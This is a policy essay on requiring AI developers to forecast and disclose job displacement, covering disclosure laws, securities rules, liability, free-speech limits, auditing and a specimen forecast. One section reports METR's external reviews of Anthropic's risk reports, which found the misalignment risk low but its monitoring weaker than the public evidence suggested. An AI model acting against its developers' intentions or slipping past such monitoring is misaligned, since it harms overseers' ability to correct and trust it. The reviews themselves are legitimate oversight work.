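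Other senators have considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described this as a "duty of care", but its title indicates that the duty concerns catastrophic harm.

An older bill, proposed by Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would create a programme at the Department of Energy to track AI's risks to national security, civil liberties and "labor protections". Developers of advanced systems would have to submit information about their products before deploying them, according to Capitol Releases (2025). They would not have to forecast job losses, but officials could use the information to make their own forecast.

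The table compares the main measures. The last three are bills, not law.

| Measure | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Is a job forecast required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the largest models | Systemic risks, serious incidents, expected dates of new capabilities | AI Office, with some summaries for the public | Not expressly |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks and safety incidents | The public and the state | No |
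| California SB 951 | Employers making mass layoffs | Jobs and functions that AI will replace | Workers, the state and local officials | No |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Developers and business customers that volunteer | Usage data | Department of Labor | No |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Public companies and federal agencies | AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining | Department of Labor | No |
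| Hawley–Blumenthal risk bill | Developers of advanced AI | Product information before deployment | Department of Energy | No |

### What shareholders are entitled to know

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus lists job displacement as a risk to the company, among risk factors that total 69,800 words by Chakravorti's count. Nolan reported that the company also acknowledged that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries".

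Securities law requires a company to disclose what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, explain that when an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and the size of its effect on the company.

A harm can be enormous for the public but immaterial to investors. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer worth $500 billion expects its next product to eliminate 200,000 jobs that pay $60,000 each. Workers would lose $12 billion a year in wages. The developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the layoffs will lead to a special tax costing it $2 billion. Its expected loss is $200 million, or 0.04 percent of its value, which it could reasonably consider too small to disclose. Shareholders might even welcome the product.

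Even investors often learn little about AI risks from company disclosures. Strauss and colleagues examined 7,856 AI-related filings that US public companies had made since November 2022 to announce significant events. Nearly all concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships and financial results, rather than risks. They also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI, as private companies, did not have to file regular public reports. A 2012 law had made it easier for large companies to stay private, partly by raising the shareholder threshold for compulsory registration from 500 to 2,000. A developer that sells shares to the public must file regular reports, but the requirements are still designed around what investors need.

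Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. At least every two years, the company must give shareholders a statement that covers its objectives for serving that benefit and those people, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about its results, and an assessment of its success.

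A bookkeeper who loses her job to Claude is arguably someone whom Anthropic's conduct materially affects, so the statement is a natural place to discuss her. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, and it could measure success by the number of charities that use Claude and leave out employment, much as a drug company could once choose a flattering outcome after its trial. The law also requires the statement to cover only past conduct, and the company doesn't have to publish it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors balance the interests, so the bookkeeper would have no such claim.

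Under securities law, a company's legal risk from a forecast also depends on when it makes the forecast. Since 1995, federal law has protected many forward-looking statements by public companies from investors' lawsuits. A prediction is protected if the company labels it as one and adds specific warnings about what could make it wrong, or if investors can't prove that the company knew it was false. The protection does not cover initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that a company selling shares for the first time has no public record for buyers to judge its predictions by, and that the company and its bankers have an unusually strong motive to be optimistic.

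If a developer wrote in its first prospectus that unemployment had only a 5 percent chance of reaching 10 percent by 2030, and unemployment then surged and led to a heavy tax on AI, shareholders could sue without overcoming this protection. The same prediction with suitable warnings would probably be safe in a later annual report. Developers therefore have good reason to keep numerical forecasts out of a first prospectus.

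A mistaken prediction would not automatically make the developer liable. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it was formed. A developer that predicted little job loss while holding an internal study that found the opposite would risk liability. Lawmakers could apply the same standard to forecasts for the public, since it penalizes concealment but not honest mistakes.

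### Why injured workers usually cannot sue

Public-impact disclosure would be less necessary if developers already had to warn the public or pay damages. A manufacturer that fails to warn of a danger can be liable for the injuries that follow, as Wyeth was to Diana Levine. But product liability mainly protects people's bodies and property. Someone who loses only money, which lawyers call pure economic loss, can rarely recover it without a contract or other special relationship with the manufacturer.

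The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) show how strictly courts apply the rule. Gas escaped from a storage site near Los Angeles for almost four months, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. Nobody doubted that the leak had hurt them, but the California Supreme Court refused to let them recover purely economic losses. If a restaurant could sue, so could its suppliers, waiters and the shops where the waiters spent their wages, and the court saw no principled way to limit who could claim. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo had warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

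Displaced workers have an even weaker case than those businesses. The gas company had at least let something go wrong, whereas a model that does a bookkeeper's work accurately has no defect. The bookkeeper's employer, not the developer, decided to dismiss her, and the law ordinarily allows firms to take work from one another by offering something cheaper. She would also have to show that a warning would have reduced her loss.

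These are limits on what judges will do without a statute, and legislatures can go further. The federal law on mass layoffs already makes employers warn workers about a purely economic harm, and workers can claim back pay if they get no notice. A House Democrat recently proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would help a bookkeeper only if its definition of harm included lost wages. A duty to forecast would be simpler to enforce, because an official could fine a developer for failing to publish a forecast and wouldn't have to prove who lost what.

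### When the state can make a company speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech because of its content, and few laws pass this test. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do so.

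Courts can review required commercial disclosures much less strictly. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. It allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's services if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and was not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

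A statement can contain accurate facts and still be too controversial to pass this test. California wanted sellers to warn that glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, was known to cause cancer. An international agency had classed it as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and several other regulators disagreed. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the state could not require the warning. Economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs at least as much as regulators disagreed about glyphosate, so a compulsory label stating that a model "causes unemployment" would almost certainly fail.

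Requiring a company to write a forecast in its own words raises a different problem. In 2022 California passed a law requiring online businesses to write a report before launching a service that children were likely to use. The businesses had to assess whether the service's design could expose children to harmful material or contacts, and plan how to reduce the risk. They would give the reports to the state's attorney general on request, but would not have to publish them.

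In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It held that the state was forcing businesses to give opinions about the harm their services might do, and that keeping those opinions confidential did not solve the problem. The judges applied strict scrutiny and pointed to less restrictive measures, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters and educating parents and children. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked much of a law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

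Opponents of a forecasting duty could rely heavily on *NetChoice*, since such a forecast is a company's opinion about the effects of its own product. But the judges indicated that making a business measure and disclose some of the risks it creates might be acceptable. They said the law in that case was different because the risk was children's exposure to speech the state disliked. A forecast of how many clerks an AI model will replace has nothing to do with disfavoured speech, so defenders of the duty could reasonably argue that it is closer to an estimate of a factory's pollution.

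California's climate laws test that argument more directly. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on how climate change could hurt their finances and what they are doing about it. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, arguing that both laws compel speech on a controversial subject.

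In August 2025 a federal district judge declined to block either law, treating the reports as commercial speech. The challengers appealed. In November, weeks before the first climate-risk reports were due, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead. It heard arguments on both laws in January 2026. The order suspending SB 261 gave no reasons and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Still, the judges treated a duty to report measured quantities more favourably than a duty to discuss future risks, and usage data differs from a forecast in the same way.

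Federal rules have for decades required public companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their results. Courts have rarely questioned such requirements, largely because they protect people deciding whether to buy or sell shares. A forecast of how an AI product will affect jobs would mostly inform voters, officials and workers who may never buy the product, so it would be harder to defend as an ordinary commercial disclosure.

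### Which parts of the duty would survive

A requirement to give usage data to a statistical agency would have the best chance of surviving a legal challenge. The data record past events, and businesses must already report figures to the federal Economic Census that they would often prefer to keep private. The main obstacle would be trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep commercial data secret and then discloses them. A company has a much weaker claim if it hands over data knowing that the government may publish them. Congress could avoid most of the problem by stating in advance what the agency would publish and limiting it to totals that don't reveal any customer.

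A requirement to report measured effects would probably survive a court challenge if it were limited to counts and comparisons defined by law. For example, a developer could have to report how use of its model for bookkeeping had changed in places where bookkeepers' employment fell. Requiring it to declare that its model caused the fall would be riskier, because economists often dispute the causes of such changes, and a statement assigning blame would more closely resemble the glyphosate warning.

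If an agency supplied the assumptions for a scenario and asked a developer to calculate the resulting demand for its products, the answer would be partly factual. But if the developer had to invent the scenarios and explain which social harms mattered most, the state would be asking for the developer's opinions.

A compulsory forecast with probabilities is the part of the duty most vulnerable in court. Even if judges accepted that preparing for mass unemployment was a compelling interest, the developer could argue that collecting the usage data and having the government make the forecast itself would be a less restrictive alternative. The state would then have to show that developers know something important that is not in the data. It would come closest with forecasts of a developer's own future products, because only the developer knows what it plans to release. A national unemployment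 forecast would be much harder to justify.

Courts would probably be more lenient toward a duty to act than toward a duty to forecast. A tax on AI revenue or a required contribution to a retraining fund regulates business and doesn't compel speech, so the government would normally need only a rational reason for it. An order to delay a model's release would be easier to challenge, since developers could argue that it restricted the publication of software or the speech the model produces. Congress might therefore find it legally easier to tax developers for the job losses that follow their products than to make them predict those losses.

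The First Amendment does not bind the EU, whose Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to run a business, but European courts allow proportionate limits on both. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers already estimate when their next dangerous capability will arrive. If the EU extended that requirement to effects on jobs and published the forecasts, American workers could read information that their own government might not be able to demand.

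## How a disclosure duty could be made credible

A disclosure can satisfy the law and still be nearly worthless, as many of the platforms' risk assessments were. A developer's credibility depends largely on how much of its disclosure others can check.

### What outsiders could check

| What the law demands | How outsiders can check it | Easiest way to game it | Main cost | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
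| Usage data | Compare records with invoices and re-sort a sample | Convenient definitions, missing products | Protecting customers' privacy | Researchers and statistical agencies |
| Measured effects | Repeat the analysis with the same data | Choosing a flattering comparison | Economists' time, access to employment records | Governments and unions |
| Scenarios | Check the arithmetic | Choosing the assumptions | Building a model | Budget planners |
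| Forecasts with probabilities | Score them after the deadline | Choosing easy questions | Legal and political risk | Planners, colleges, some workers |
| Action | See whether the company paid or waited | Shading the figure that triggers it | Possibly very large | Displaced workers |

Usage data are the easiest to verify, because most business customers pay by volume. An auditor could check the reported volume against invoices, then independently sort a random sample of conversations by occupation. But some records don't exist, because many large customers insist that a developer keep none of their data, and a developer that lets anyone download its model usually can't see how people use it.

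To check a report of measured effects, outsiders need employment records as well. Otherwise a developer can try different age groups, dates and comparison groups until the result looks mild. Klinova and Bell hoped that such measurements would also help people distinguish AI that complements workers from "empty claims" that it does.

Scenarios would be more useful if a public body set the assumptions. The Federal Reserve does this for large banks by describing an imaginary recession and estimating what each bank would lose in it. If every AI developer had to assume the same recession and the same speed of wage adjustment, differences between their results would better reflect differences between their products.

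A forecast is easy to score once its deadline has passed, but the score is informative only if someone other than the developer chose the question. A developer could give a 1 percent chance to each of a hundred extremely unlikely events, such as every bookkeeper in the country losing their job by Christmas, and earn an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001 when none of them happened.

A duty to act helps displaced workers most directly, but it would give developers the strongest reason to distort their figures if their own measurements decided what they paid, as in Klinova and Bell's plan. Official statistics would be a safer trigger for that duty, though they can be slow. Anthropic notes that a 1970 US programme extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but that its triggers can work late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic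 also wants governments to watch wages and labour force participation, since the unemployment rate misses some of the harm.

### Pooling data and protecting secrets

One developer's records can mislead even if they are accurate. Suppose businesses used developer A for 30 million bookkeeping tasks last year and developer B for 10 million. This year the figures are 20 million and 35 million. A's records show use falling by a third, although total use rose from 40 million to 55 million tasks. Only somebody with both sets of records would know that customers had switched suppliers and were automating more.

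A law could exempt small developers and still lose little information about disruption. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and also has a threshold based on the computing power used in training. Revenue from business customers would be a better test for effects on jobs, since a model that was cheap to train may replace clerks just as effectively as an expensive one.

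Exempt companies could still have a reason to join the reporting system. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive what others contribute. Developers would share information about risks and safeguards with one another and with independent experts, but send usage trends and other commercially sensitive details only to government. A system for reporting effects on jobs could similarly give contributors early access to the combined totals.

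Totals can also reveal confidential figures. If an agency published the total for a field with only two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Customers' figures can be exposed in a similar way. Suppose firms in a county used AI for 500,000 bookkeeping tasks, and firms with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 120,000 of them. If the county has only one larger firm, anyone can work out that it accounted for the other 380,000. Statistical agencies prevent this by withholding some figures or adding small random errors, which makes local data less precise.

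Users' conversations need stronger protection because they may contain medical or financial details. The agency could supply software that sorts conversations on the developer's computers and sends out only counts. Approved researchers who needed more detail could work in a secure facility, as they already do with confidential US census records. Federal law makes leaking confidential statistical data a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

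The same law generally prevents agencies from using statistical data to punish the company that supplied it. That should make developers more willing to cooperate, but it means a separate regulator with its own power to demand records would have to investigate dishonesty.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

The best recent example of an outsider checking a developer's self-assessment concerns safety rather than jobs. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit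 to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could not have discovered this. However, the reviewers relied entirely on the internal report, so they could find weak arguments in it but not facts that Anthropic had left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi gave the company credit for volunteering awkward facts, but on the presumption that it had not silently omitted the worst ones.

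Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only small changes after receiving the company's comments. Still, when a company has a veto, the public can't tell whether it has blocked other reviews.

The terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

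The first results came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what it meant.

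A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February edition. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

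A reviewer with access to the company's files on a jobs forecast could check whether the published probability matched what the company's economists had told its managers, and whether the company had left out an unwelcome study. The reviewer could not establish that the forecast was right, because the economists themselves might not know how quickly employers would change their hiring.

METR's position also shows the limits of access that a company grants voluntarily. Four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had shaped the process, which let companies withdraw silently and left out some unflattering claims. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't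 revoke.

Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a government bank supervisor. A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, and reviewers of a compulsory forecast would need similar protection from dismissal. But the claim that METR is no meaningful check goes too far, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on points that matter to the company.

### Making concealment costly

Developers could register their studies in advance, as drug researchers do, which could prevent some dishonesty rather than leave reviewers to find it. Forecasts could also go on a public register. An agency could set perhaps 20 questions a year and require answers by a fixed date. Developers could revise an answer when they learned something new, but the agency would keep every version on the register and weight each version's score by how long it stood. This would stop a developer that had been wrong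 for 23 months from earning an excellent score by changing its answer in the last week.

Forecasts that might alarm investors could stay sealed until their deadline. This would build a record of how accurate they were without causing layoffs or a fall in share prices, but it would give the public no warning. Sealing would be most useful during a trial period, before anyone knows whether developers forecast well.

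If the law punishes concealment but not honest mistakes, the fine has to be high enough to make up for the chance that concealment goes undiscovered. Suppose hiding a study is worth $50 million to a developer and investigators discover one concealed study in five. A fine of $100 million would cost the developer only $20 million on average, so hiding the study would still be profitable. To deter concealment, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. If random inspections raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine above $100 million would be enough.

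Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) similarly argue in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that securities disclosure rules work when regulators define in plain English what companies must report and then bring cases, since "prosecution precedes best practice".

Inspectors will miss things that employees know. When Frances Haugen took Facebook's research to the US securities regulator, she argued that the company had misled investors. An economist whose employer hid a study of job losses might have no such argument, because hiding it may not affect investors and no law requires the company to publish it. California's main whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. If concealing such a study were illegal, that law would cover the economist, and Congress could write similar protection into a federal duty. Employees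 would also need a confidential way to submit documents, because a company can easily deny a general description of a missing study.

### A specimen forecast

Everything in this example is invented. On 1 March 2027 a developer called Larkfield publishes a disclosure about the country's 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks. Over the past year, businesses used its models to reconcile accounts 240 million times, up from 90 million the year before. In 60 percent of cases no person approved the result, up from 35 percent.

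A public agency has asked Larkfield how likely it is that the number of clerks, as measured by the official employment survey, will fall by at least 5, 10 or 20 percent within 24 months. Larkfield gives a 35 percent chance of a fall of at least 10 percent, or 150,000 jobs.

Larkfield says it expects to release a cheaper model within six months that can prepare a firm's monthly accounts, and that two makers of accounting software plan to build it into their products. Clerk employment was already shrinking by about 1.5 percent a year. But small firms rarely change software quickly, and many owners want a person to answer for mistakes. Larkfield also says it can't see how many clerks its customers employ.

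The agency publishes a rival forecast. Job advertisements show steady demand for clerks, and the agency doesn't know about the cheaper model, so it puts the chance of a fall of at least 10 percent at only 20 percent.

In March 2029 the survey counts 1.32 million clerks, a fall of 12 percent.

| Fall in employment | Larkfield | Agency | Did it happen? | Larkfield's squared gap | Agency's squared gap |
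|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 60% | 50% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| At least 10% | 35% | 20% | Yes | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| At least 20% | 10% | 5% | No | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.20** | **0.30** |

Larkfield did better, but this is weak evidence that it is the better forecaster. Suppose that across many occupations the true chance of such a fall was 35 percent, and that Larkfield always said 35 and the agency always said 20. It would take about 160 independent forecasts to clearly distinguish Larkfield's advantage from luck. At 40 forecasts a year, that would take four years of forecasting and two more of waiting for the last results. The real wait would be longer, because one recession can affect all the occupations, so the forecasts are not fully independent.

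The score also doesn't show what caused the fall. The agency might find that employment fell by 15 percent in areas where AI use for bookkeeping grew fastest and by 9 percent where it grew slowest. That would suggest AI contributed, though the areas might have differed in other ways.

People could have used the forecast long before anyone scored it. A state with 30,000 bookkeeping clerks would have known in 2027 that Larkfield put the chance of losing 3,000 of those jobs at about one in three, assuming the state followed the national trend. The state could have prepared a retraining programme without yet paying for all the places.

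### Whether mandated disclosure changes conduct

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, makes the strongest general criticism of such schemes. It argues that requiring disclosure is among the most common forms of regulation and among the least successful. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. A failure at any stage can make the disclosure useless. Lawmakers like the method anyway because it seems cheap and offends few people.

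There is good evidence that people don't read disclosures. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. A bookkeeper is unlikely to read a developer's 100-page report, and even if she did, it might not tell her whether her own employer would keep her.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticised disclosures meant to help ordinary people make complicated, unfamiliar choices. Other disclosures work through people who read them for a living. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required many US factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The law, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, did not require them to release less. When the first figures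 came out in 1989, journalists and campaigners named the biggest polluters, and the economist James Hamilton found that the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

The register does not account for all of that fall, because air pollution laws also became stricter and some factories changed how they estimated their releases. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared the reports with government air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors did not show declines as large as the factories had reported. Even so, the register probably changed some companies' conduct, and outsiders could test its figures because the government measured the air separately.

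Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure schemes in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and concluded that information changes conduct when it fits into decisions people already make and companies notice and respond to those decisions. One of their examples was Los Angeles County, which from 1998 had restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. An early study credited the grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the evidence and traced the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades began. The principle still seems sound, but the grades, one of its best-known successes, may not have reduced food poisoning.

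Applied to AI, the principle suggests writing forecasts for people who make a recurring decision. A community college that sets the size of its bookkeeping course every spring could use a forecast that arrived in February and followed the government's occupational categories. A union could use one in pay negotiations. Disclosure is less certain to change developers' own conduct. Investors punished polluters partly because toxic waste can lead to lawsuits and cleanup costs, but they may welcome news that a product replaces workers.

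### Leaving the forecast to a public agency

The main alternative is for developers to supply data and a public agency to make the forecast. This removes the developer's commercial bias and avoids most of the free-speech problem. Anthropic supports a small government unit that would follow AI's effects in each part of the economy and flag early signs of trouble. It concedes that "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story". An AI forecasting unit could publish comparisons of its past forecasts with what happened, as the Congressional Budget Office already does with the economic forecasts it makes for Congress.

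Kolt and colleagues write that a government body receiving sensitive information from developers would need secure systems, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. They expect building these capacities to take considerable time and talent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is good at measuring employment but has little experience judging AI models, and AI companies pay people with that skill far more than the government does.

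Political pressure could also undermine an agency's independence. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after it published weak employment figures. He said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. An agency that forecast rising unemployment before an election could face similar pressure, so its head would need a fixed term and strong protection from dismissal. Developers' rival forecasts would provide a further check, since a government would find it harder to suppress an unwelcome forecast if several companies had published similar ones.

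Even a skilled and independent agency would know too little about upcoming models. Usage data cover models that customers already have, and the specimen forecasts differed largely because only Larkfield knew about its cheaper model. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell the government about upcoming training runs and the expected uses of their models. To help the agency forecast effects on jobs, a developer could also report a model's likely release date, its price and the tasks the developer expects it to do without supervision. These are still forecasts, but short-range ones, which developers are best placed to make.

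The agency would have to keep this information confidential, because early news of a cheap new model could move share prices or help a competitor. It could publish its employment forecast without naming the developers whose plans influenced it. But if only one company was close to automating bookkeeping, a sudden rise in forecast job losses might reveal that company's plans.
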